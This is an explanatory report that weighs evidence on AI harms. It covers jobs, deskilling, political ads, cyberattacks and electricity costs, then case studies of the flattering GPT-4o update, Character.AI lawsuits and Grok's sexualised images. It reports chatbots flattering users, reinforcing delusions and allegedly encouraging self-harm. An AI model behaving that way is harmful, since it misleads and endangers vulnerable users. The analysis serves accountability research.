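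The baseline is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones. This shortfall had grown from 15% in July 2025. Workers aged 35 to 49 had no similar shortfall, and their employment in the exposed occupations rose by about 10%.

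Total employment in the sample rose by 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%. Much of the change among young people is a shift from one kind of work to another. Of every 1,000 people aged 22 to 25 in the sample in November 2022, about 570 worked in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall in those groups removes about 63 jobs and 10% growth elsewhere adds 43, for a net loss of about 20.

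The decline came from employers hiring fewer young people. Those who already had jobs exposed to AI left or lost them less often than before. The models of displacement describe laid-off workers waiting for retraining, but the young people affected here were never hired, so a longer notice period for layoffs would not help them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations. The table shows how much more slowly young people's employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for each one.

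| Adjustment | Gap for ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, which could be chance |

Interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022, seem to explain very little of the gap. Adjusting for education halves it, but this result is hard to interpret. The adjustment removes part of AI's own effect if AI is best at the sort of knowledge that colleges teach. But if school and college closures in the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared, the smaller figure is closer to the truth.

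The pandemic also complicates the comparison because exposed occupations boomed in 2020. Young people's employment in these occupations, relative to the least exposed ones, rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level and has since fallen by about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, and this reversal was complete by November 2022. The other 17 points came later, so the end of the boom does not explain them.

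Data on how people use AI provide the most specific evidence that it is involved. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task or gets help doing it. Among the youngest workers, employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand over tasks, and this link is steadily weaker among older workers. High interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

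They also compare states, which comes close to testing the speed route. In the states that use Claude most, employment of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19%, and the decline was smallest in the states that use it least. This is what the speed route predicts, but the states with the most use probably also have more technology firms, which could explain some of the difference. The comparison is also based on how much people use AI rather than how fast it arrived, so it cannot show whether the same amount of AI would have done less harm if it had arrived over ten years. The data don't show a missing safeguard either, since nothing suggests that the products were faulty.

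### Danish records

Danish records, unlike the American payrolls, make it possible to compare workplaces that adopted AI with those that did not. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, such as journalism, accounting and software development. They linked the answers to official records of everyone's pay and hours up to December 2024.

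Chatbot users already earned more than non-users before ChatGPT's release. After the release, pay and hours changed at about the same rate in both groups, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. The result is the same for daily users and for people who say chatbots save them more than an hour a day.

Denmark has also seen a decline in early-career jobs in several of these occupations. Young workers' share of employment in them was about 8% and fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. But workplaces that encourage chatbot use did not lose young workers any faster than others. According to Humlum and Vestergaard, chatbot adoption could account for at most 0.14 points of the fall.

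This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms adopt chatbots and then stop hiring juniors, but weaker evidence against AI being a cause of the decline at all. About 40% of workers had used a chatbot at work even where their employer neither encouraged nor supplied one, so the comparison is between workplaces with more chatbot use and workplaces with less. A firm that freezes junior hiring because it expects to automate next year also counts as a non-adopter. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such anticipation would push their estimates towards zero, but they give several arguments that effects on non-adopters have been small.

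### Why the studies disagree

The periods covered explain only part of the difference between the Danish and American results. The Danish records end in 2024, while the American payrolls run to mid-2026, when AI could do much more, but the American gap was already large in 2024.

A bigger reason is that most American studies compare occupations or industries, while the Danish one compares employers. If every publisher hires fewer junior editors, whether or not it uses AI, a study of occupations will show a decline, but a study of employers will show no difference between those that use AI and those that don't. One American study of employers, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, did find an effect. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), it found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment inside firms that adopted AI, mainly because they slowed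 hiring. The study identified adopters from job advertisements for workers with AI skills. This method may pick out firms that are reorganising around AI, whereas the Danish survey also counts employers that only tell staff they may use a chatbot.

The payroll sample also overrepresents large employers and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in ADP's payrolls but 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the survey's gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two sources show similar gaps, both above 20 points, in professional services, information and finance. They differ most in education, health care and public administration. The decline therefore looks real in office industries, but 19% is probably too high for the economy as a whole.

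Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found a similar pattern in government payroll records, which cover employers by state and industry. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Up to a quarter of the relative decline may be due to interest rates. Hiring dropped almost immediately, which slightly weakens the view that AI took over the work, since few employers can have reorganised around a chatbot within months.

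Studies of unemployment find much smaller effects. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at June, July and August 2026, the months when new graduates look for work and their unemployment is always highest. The graduates' unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who want a job but are not searching adds nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate also shows no significant increase in 2026.

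These results can all be true. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café is missing from the exposed occupations but is not unemployed. In the example of 1,000 young workers, 63 exposed jobs disappear but total employment falls by only about 20, a drop that a household survey could easily miss. The graduate's loss may still be large, because a first job usually teaches the skills needed for the next one.

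Remote work is the most serious rival explanation. Associated Press' *Young and unemployed?* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study which concluded that remote work is the main cause of graduates' higher unemployment, because it makes businesses reluctant to hire inexperienced people. Fairlie and Wu also found some link with remote work in 2026. In the payroll data, though, accounting for remote work removes only about 3 of the 18 points. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work explains much more. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that study's method as closely as they could with payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of young people among new hires.

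In September 2026, 88% of graduates aged 22 to 26 had a job, about one and a half percentage points below the level just before the pandemic, according to *AI, work from home, and the young-graduate job market* (Tedeschi, 2026). Employment of young people without degrees fell slightly more over roughly the same period. They are less likely to do work exposed to AI, so something else must be hurting their employment.

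Higher Ed Dive reports a 2026 estimate by economists Rodgers and Kassens that attributes about a third of the rise in unemployment among people aged 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI skills. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* lists rising demand for AI jobs as one of five factors, alongside changes such as falling overall labour demand and shrinking manufacturing. This factor measures employers asking more of applicants rather than automation of their work.

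The largest figure comes from a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Irwin and Brown (2026) describe in *1m+ missing jobs*. It puts white-collar employment 1.5 million below its expected level, a shortfall of about 4.5%. The expected level is a straight-line extension of growth from 2005 to 2019, so it doesn't account for other changes since then, such as the high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree that the researchers themselves mention. A narrower but more useful finding is that in industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

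### Fewer computer science students

Students seem to have noticed AI's effects on computing jobs. *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, 2026) reports that enrolment in computer and information science fell from the previous year by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% in graduate programmes. Overall undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, and enrolment in health subjects rose by 6.2% at four-year colleges. These figures are preliminary, but the gap between computing and overall enrolment is too wide for a revision to close.

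Graduate programmes also face other problems. Michigan Public (2026) reported in January that visa restrictions and cancelled research funding had reduced the number of international students after years of rapid growth, and a Clearinghouse researcher cited both this decline and AI as reasons for the shift away from computing. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also cites new limits on federal graduate loans. Enrolment has fallen in other subjects too. Quinn (2026), in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*, reports that the number of new full-time graduate students across science, engineering and health fell by about 10% between 2024 and 2025.

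Two-year colleges give the cleanest comparison, because they have few international students and no graduate loans. Their computing enrolment fell just as fast, so worries about jobs are a likely cause there. The fall may not be a harm, because students who avoid a shrinking trade are adjusting, and the speed route depends on people being unable to adjust in time. But these students are guessing what the job market will be like in four years. Computing enrolment also fell for several years after the dot-com crash of 2000, and demand for programmers then recovered.

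### Doctors after AI

The trials of students and programmers lasted at most a few months, and nearly all the participants were learning something new. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced a system that highlights adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous.

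In the three months before the AI system was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without the system. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The doctors may have come to rely on the system's highlighting and searched less carefully without it.

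They may also have been tired or had less time for each examination, because their total, including examinations with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%. Perhaps the system could not make up for lost vigilance, but a heavier workload or a change in the patients would produce the same result. A better study would randomly choose which centres get the system and keep the workload constant.

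Experienced doctors appear to have lost some of their skill within three months of the system's introduction. The system did what its makers intended, so a stricter test before sale would not have caught this loss. Regular practice without AI, like pilots' practice at flying by hand, might prevent it, but that would be a rule for hospitals rather than AI developers. Budzyń and colleagues did not compare fast adoption with slow, so it is not clear that introducing the system over two years would have helped.

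### Political advertising without labels

The 2026 US midterm elections were the first in which campaigns used AI-generated advertising on a large scale. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026), published on 4 September, listed at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI, with at least $80 million spent on them. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the list had grown to 220 ads by mid-October, with spending of at least $137 million. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026) gives a later total of $187 million, more than 3,000 times the figure for 2024.

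The growth in AI political ads looks dramatic because it started from almost nothing. AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising, forecast in 2025 that the whole election cycle would cost about $10.8 billion, so AI ads made up roughly 2% of spending. That estimate could be too low because researchers miss ads in which the AI is too good to notice, or too high because the totals count everything spent on showing an ad, even if AI supplied only a few seconds of background footage.

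Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of the AI videos carried no disclosure. Some of these undisclosed ads used AI in place of stock footage, which probably misled nobody, while others showed real candidates saying things they never said. The percentage covers both kinds and doesn't measure what viewers believed. In October, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the electoral effect was still unknown.

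No federal rule covers AI in political ads, and Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws for the many ads without disclosure. But Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, reports that state laws have not stopped the problem. Comparing similar ads in states with and without such laws would show whether the laws help. Because the laws bind advertisers, however, the comparison would provide little evidence of whether AI developers had been careless.

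The persuasion trials suggest that equally matched campaigns might cancel out each other's effects. But about 90% of the AI ads in Nieman Lab's report came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party, so if the ads persuade people at all, the effect would mostly favor that party.

### Twice as many papers to review

STOC is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, where experts review the submissions. The last two editions each drew about 800 papers, while the public list for the 2027 edition had 1,665 in November 2026. If each paper needs three reviews, the total rises from about 2,400 to about 5,000, but the number of expert reviewers has not doubled.

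The programme committee had already expected problems, writing in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It limited each author to five submissions, made the submissions public under their authors' names and required a video of an author explaining the work. The number of submissions still doubled.

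AI is the most likely cause, because ordinary growth in the field could hardly double submissions in a year. But the new rules may have changed who submits, and nobody has measured how many of the papers AI helped to write. Some of the extra papers may be very good, since AI now proves important theorems, but a count of submissions doesn't measure their quality.

This case looks the most like the speed route, because the tools work, the volume arrived within a year and the number of qualified readers grows slowly. But the committee changed its rules before the deadline, much faster than a legislature could have. It also has no duty to accept everyone, whereas a court or benefits office cannot tell the public to send fewer claims.

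### More cyberattacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not a new kind of attack. The report gives no count, so other researchers cannot check the size of the increase.

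Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month. The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from fewer than 7 to about 52.

The count of reported breaches does not include their causes. People think many of the breaches involved AI, but a company that files a report often does not know how the intruder worked. One attack on a shared supplier can also lead hundreds of its customers to report separately, which would overstate the number of attacks, though not the number of victims. Counting separate intrusions and recording how investigators recognised AI in each would resolve much of this uncertainty.

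The British agency's account suggests that missing safeguards played a part. Attackers used cheap open models or bought illicit access to closed ones. Developers of closed models could check their customers more strictly, but requiring this would not affect open models. There are no published figures on how many attacks used each type. The agency also judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen, so the victims were themselves responsible for much of the lack of care. Speed may also matter, since organisations that had put off updating their systems for years had only weeks to catch up.

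### Electricity and market shares

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimated that US data centres used 58 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2014 and 176 in 2023, or 4.4% of the national total. The specialised servers that run AI used more than 40 terawatt-hours of the 2023 total, up from less than 2 in 2017. The laboratory based these estimates on equipment sales because most operators do not publish their meter readings. Consumption has grown a great deal since 2023.

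The effect on prices is clearest in the region run by PJM, a grid operator that serves about 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions in which power plant owners commit to having their plants available in a future year. In the auction for the year starting in June 2025, the price rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt-day, and the total bill came to $14.7 billion. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, recalculated the auction without data centres' demand and attributed $9.3 billion of the bill to that demand. That is about $140 for each person in the region, although businesses pay part of it.

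Recalculating an auction with the real bids gives a much better comparison than most of these studies have. The recalculation holds constant the retiring power plants and auction rule changes that also raised the price, but it does not separate AI from other computing. The speed of demand growth is plausibly part of the cause, since PJM held the auction less than a year before the power was needed and a new plant takes several years to build. If the same demand had been spread over ten years, suppliers would have had time to respond.

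Growing electricity demand does not always raise bills. *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (Wiser et al., 2025) found that between 2019 and 2024, prices tended to rise less in states where electricity use grew faster. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, so more customers can share it while the grid has spare capacity. Once that capacity runs out, growing demand can raise prices, as in the PJM auction.

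Market concentration is easier to calculate than to interpret. In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated how much businesses spend on each developer's language models.

| Developer | Share in 2023 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |

Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding up the squares of all the shares in a market. These three shares alone give 2,693 in 2023 and 2,770 in 2025, both above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in US merger guidelines. Concentration barely changed by that measure, but the leader lost nearly half its share and a company that started with 12% took first place. That does not fit the idea that an early lead compounds until nobody can catch up. The shares also don't show whether customers paid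 too much or how much political influence the companies had, and no comparable index measures that influence.

### From the best measured harm to the worst

The ranking below reflects the quality of the evidence, not the size of the harm. A harm ranks higher if the data record it directly and the comparison gives good reason to blame AI for it. Cybercrime comes last because its figures are poor, but it may well be a larger harm than several ranked above it.

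| Harm | Best measurement | Speed or missing safeguard as the cause | Benefit in the same or a related study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity costs | $9.3 billion on one year's bill in PJM | Speed likely, though not separated from total demand | Fixed grid costs shared more widely where capacity is spare |
| Entry-level jobs | 19% shortfall in large US payrolls, 12% fall in official records | Neither shown | Time savings for Danish users, more jobs for experienced workers |
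| Doctors' skills | Detection without AI down 6 points | Neither shown | Detection 3 points higher with AI than without it in the same months |
| Overloaded reviewers | Submissions doubled in a year | Speed likely | Possibly more good papers, not measured |
| Computer science enrolment | Falls of 10% to 12% in a year | Speed possible | Growth in health subjects |
| Market concentration | Three firms with 88% of business spending | Neither shown | New leader within two years |
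| Undisclosed political ads | More than 70% of 220 videos | Missing disclosure rules, with unknown effect | None measured |
| Cybercrime | Breach reports up about eightfold in Japan | Weak safeguards likely for some attacks | None measured |

Entry-level jobs rank below electricity, although the data on jobs are far richer, because nobody can observe how the labour market would have developed without AI. The colonoscopy study is small but ranks third because a missed adenoma is itself a harm, while an unlabelled ad or an unfilled place in a programming course may not be.

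Some of the measured benefits are substantial. In Danish workplaces that encourage chatbot use and provide both chatbots and training, 19% of workers report saving more than an hour a day. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for chatbot users who changed occupation than for other employed Danes, though people often change jobs for better pay. Too few users changed occupation to affect the average. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks, so their employers may have gained more than they did.

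The gains and losses also fall on different people. The Danish survey covers people who have jobs in exposed occupations, while American payroll data suggest that the main losers are people who were never hired into them. A survey of users will therefore tend to capture the benefits and miss most of the losses, even if every answer is accurate.

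## Court cases, incident reports and what they can show

Lawsuits and incident reports sometimes reveal a good deal about what a developer knew or decided before a harm occurred. Payroll records and electricity bills can measure the harm, but they reveal little about those earlier decisions or what the developer knew. However, the cases in lawsuits and incident reports are not a random sample, and courts have tested few of the claims.

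### Two counts of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of events in which AI reportedly harmed someone or nearly did. Anyone can submit a news story or court filing. Editors group all reports of one event under a single number, so 45 reports about a school shooting in British Columbia count as one incident. Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors do not decide whether an allegation is true. Incident numbers had reached at least 1,836 by late November 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Large language model developers*), but the total number of incidents may be slightly lower because editors sometimes merge two entries.

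The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated count. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and passes on those about AI. Language models then decide whether each event is an "incident", where AI did harm, or a "hazard", where it plausibly could. The OECD does not verify the stories. In early December 2026, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,672 incidents and hazards. Recent entries, each counted once, included a romance scam in Taiwan that bank staff stopped in time, an Indian drone test and an investor's warning about human extinction.

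The OECD had listed about 18,935 entries on 10 November, so the monitor is growing by roughly 28 a day. Some entries are probably duplicates. The monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A lawsuit that returns to the news every few months could therefore be counted several times.

The AI Incident Database is also growing faster. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) listed 108 new entries for the three months to January 2026, and a later roundup by Atherton listed 148 for May to July. But at least 15 of those 148 concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people, where Atherton had noticed AI-generated videos around an election and then searched back through the local press. Other entries covered older incidents, including a wrongful arrest from 2021.

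Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that Atherton attributes part of the rise to closer media scrutiny. Greater use of AI can also raise the count, even if each product becomes safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot's users double and the incidents involving it rise by half. The risk per user then falls by a quarter. That risk is a better guide to the developer's care than the total number of incidents, which is more useful for judging societal-scale harm.

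The counts also miss a great deal. Most people who lose money to a scam never appear in a newspaper, and the developer is unknown in more than a third of the incidents since 2023, so it is impossible to say whose safeguard failed in those cases. Only 5 of the 148 incidents concerned jobs, prices or other economic harms. Most accumulative harm is left out because an incident has to involve identifiable events. A programming job that an employer never created is not an event, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to treat a statistical disparity as an incident unless they can identify the events behind it.

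Single cases are more useful than the totals for testing the argument. In three well-known cases, readers can ask what harm occurred, which safeguard was missing, whether haste or rivalry explains the omission, and whether a shared standard would have prevented the harm.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later. About 500 million people a week used ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a small effect on each person could have been large in total. Nobody has measured that effect, and OpenAI's account does not identify any injured user.

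The cause is unusually clear because OpenAI explained it. After a model's basic training, the company has it write many answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Cheng and colleagues later found that people rate flattering answers more highly, so training on ratings would tend to produce more of them.

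None of OpenAI's release tests measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but a small trial with real users went well, and the company released it. OpenAI later described the release as "the wrong call" and promised that such doubts could stop a launch even when user trials look good.

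These admissions by OpenAI are stronger evidence than an allegation in a lawsuit. They show that a missing test let a faulty product reach the public, but not that a race was responsible, since OpenAI mentioned neither a rival nor a deadline. A company with no competitors might also train its chatbot on what users like, because satisfied users keep paying.

A rule requiring every developer to test for flattery would probably have caught the fault. OpenAI began adding such a test within days, so the test was clearly feasible, but it is less certain that anyone would have thought to write the rule in advance. A broader rule, such as one that lets experienced testers delay a release for reasons they cannot yet measure, might also have worked.

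Commercial pressure is another reason to make the rule a shared one. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days.

### The claims about rushed testing

The claims about rushed testing concern the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state alleges that OpenAI moved the launch up to the day before Google released an updated model. It also alleges that OpenAI spent one week on tests that should have taken months, and that safety staff had demanded more time. When the Washington Post published a similar account from employees in July 2024, OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but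 acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

If internal messages confirm Florida's account, they will show that a rival's schedule determined the length of a test. That would be better evidence for the first step than anything in the companies' published policies. It would still be hard to connect the short test to later injuries. OpenAI had no release test for flattery even in April 2025, so testers given several months in 2024 might have looked for other dangers.

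Incident dates help to separate the effects of GPT-4o's launch from those of its flattering April 2025 update. The AI Incident Database has an entry from March 2025, a month before the update, on a man whose delusions GPT-4o allegedly reinforced before he attempted suicide. Another entry concerns a Florida pastor who went to hospital with a dangerous blood clot in July 2025, after GPT-4o had allegedly discouraged him from seeking care. OpenAI had withdrawn the update by then. The update therefore could not have contributed to either case, though GPT-4o's general design could have.

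On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own state courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some instances encouraged people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety. The states want penalties, damages and changes to the product. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI can demonstrate that those models share human values.

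The suits allege different motives. Florida's attorney general accused Altman and OpenAI of putting "the AI race" ahead of children's safety, as Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports. The eight states describe a reckless pursuit of profit, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). A company can pursue profit recklessly without any rival, so the eight suits are closer to a claim about externalities than one about race dynamics. They also rest on consumer protection law, so to win, the states must show that OpenAI misled people but need not prove why it tested as it did.

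OpenAI disputes that it has been careless. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report by the newsletter Platformer, quotes its statement that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls and break reminders. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. OpenAI also called for policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company", which is a request for a shared standard. The request serves OpenAI's interests as a defendant, but it also seems reasonable in light of the models of rivalry.

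Investigators may learn more than these suits reveal. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). A record of the planned and actual testing dates for GPT-4o would do a lot to settle the argument about its launch.

### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play invented or famous characters. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an intense emotional and sexual relationship and had responded badly when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Other families also sued, some after a child's death and others whose children had survived. In a more recent entry in the AI Incident Database, the company's chatbots reportedly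 exposed an 11-year-old to sexual, violent and self-harm content.

The claim that a chatbot caused these deaths is an allegation, and it is hard to prove because suicide usually has several causes. Character.AI expressed sympathy, contested the claims and argued that the chatbots' words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the Florida case proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether it would justify a claim, so the ruling was not a finding against the company. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with several of the families, and no jury heard those cases.

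The families complained of weak age checks, sexual content and a poor response to users in crisis, and Character.AI made changes in all three areas. After the first suit it announced that messages about self-harm would bring up a link to a crisis line, and it later built a separate model for teenagers. In November 2025 it barred people under 18 from open-ended conversations. These steps show that stronger safeguards were possible, but they do not show that the company was negligent in lacking them earlier. American courts generally do not allow later improvements as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise avoid making them.

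The evidence on haste is suggestive. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a chatbot at Google, which was reluctant to release it, partly because of safety concerns. They left, and Shazeer later said in an interview that large companies face too much risk to their brands to launch anything fun. The same engineers, with similar technology, met more caution at a company with an established reputation than at one without. This is evidence that reputation restrains developers and that newcomers have less of it to lose, but not that Character.AI skipped a particular safeguard because a competitor was close behind. Google told reporters that it and Character.AI were separate companies and that it had no part in designing the product.

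A shared standard could have required the age limits and crisis procedures from the start. It would also have covered other companion apps, which Character.AI could not stop a teenager from downloading instead. Nobody can know whether such rules would have saved a particular child, because teenagers can lie about their age and may not act on a crisis message.

On 12 October 2026 Character.AI announced its bankruptcy, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The lawsuits may have contributed, but so may the loss of younger users or an ordinary shortage of revenue. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes a further worry that years of intimate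 conversations would pass to a new owner. The company says user data will move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

Liability law can't fully compensate injured people when the company that owes them doesn't have enough money. If it owes $100 million and has $32 million, they lose at least two-thirds of their compensation, even if their claims are sound. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to be careful. Timing made this problem worse in the case of Character.AI, because in August 2024, two months before the first suit, Google had reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license its technology in a deal that bought out its investors and took its founders back to Google. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would have to pay and would probably charge careless developers more.

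### Sexualised images from Grok

In late December 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, let users of the social network X turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised pictures. Booth cites an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour. That figure is uncertain, but the harm is easier to establish than in the chatbot cases, because the images exist and nobody has to reconstruct a victim's state of mind.

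In January 2026, after the uproar, xAI restricted image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. If the company could add these restrictions within weeks, it could presumably have added them before the release. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors that Grok had made. The new restrictions may not have stopped all such misuse. The AI Incident Database has an entry from April 2026 on a Pennsylvania man accused of using Grok to create child sexual abuse material, although that may be the date of his arrest rather than of the alleged offense.

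Governments responded unusually quickly. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X in January. Later that month, the European Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features to its service in the EU. That is close to asking which safeguard was missing. A formal decision would be far better evidence than newspaper reports, but the opening of an investigation shows only that a regulator had grounds for suspicion.

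There is little public evidence that xAI rushed this update to beat a competitor. But rivalry may have led xAI, as a newcomer, to attract customers by refusing fewer requests, much like the lenient garages of New York and Chile. It had advertised Grok as less restricted than other chatbots, and in August 2025 it had given its image and video generator a "spicy" mode for suggestive content. However, Musk also defends permissiveness as a matter of free speech, so xAI might have made the same choice without any rivals.

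A shared standard is more likely to have made a difference in the Grok case than in the other two. The EU's ban on sexual deepfake systems, which took effect almost a year later, describes the episode almost exactly. Developers can test for the fault in an afternoon by asking for the images. If Grok had refused, some users would have turned to specialised "nudify" apps or open-weight models, but those tools take more effort and do not publish the result on a social network under the victim's own post.

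The episode happened even though sexual images of children were already illegal in most countries. Existing law mostly punishes people after they make or share an image. The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after the victim complains. At the estimated rate, Grok would have produced another 320,000 such images in that time.

### From single cases to general claims

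A good case can show in detail how a harm came about. Before OpenAI explained its update, outsiders could only guess that user ratings had taught ChatGPT to flatter. Internal documents can also supply figures that outsiders could not calculate. Booth mentions a Reuters report on documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and overly inclusive.

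Lawsuits bring out internal company documents only if they last long enough for the parties to exchange evidence. A settlement gives a family compensation sooner and spares it a trial, but it usually also ends that exchange, so the public may never learn what the company's staff had warned about. Regulators can avoid this by publishing their findings, and courts can help by unsealing documents the parties have already exchanged.

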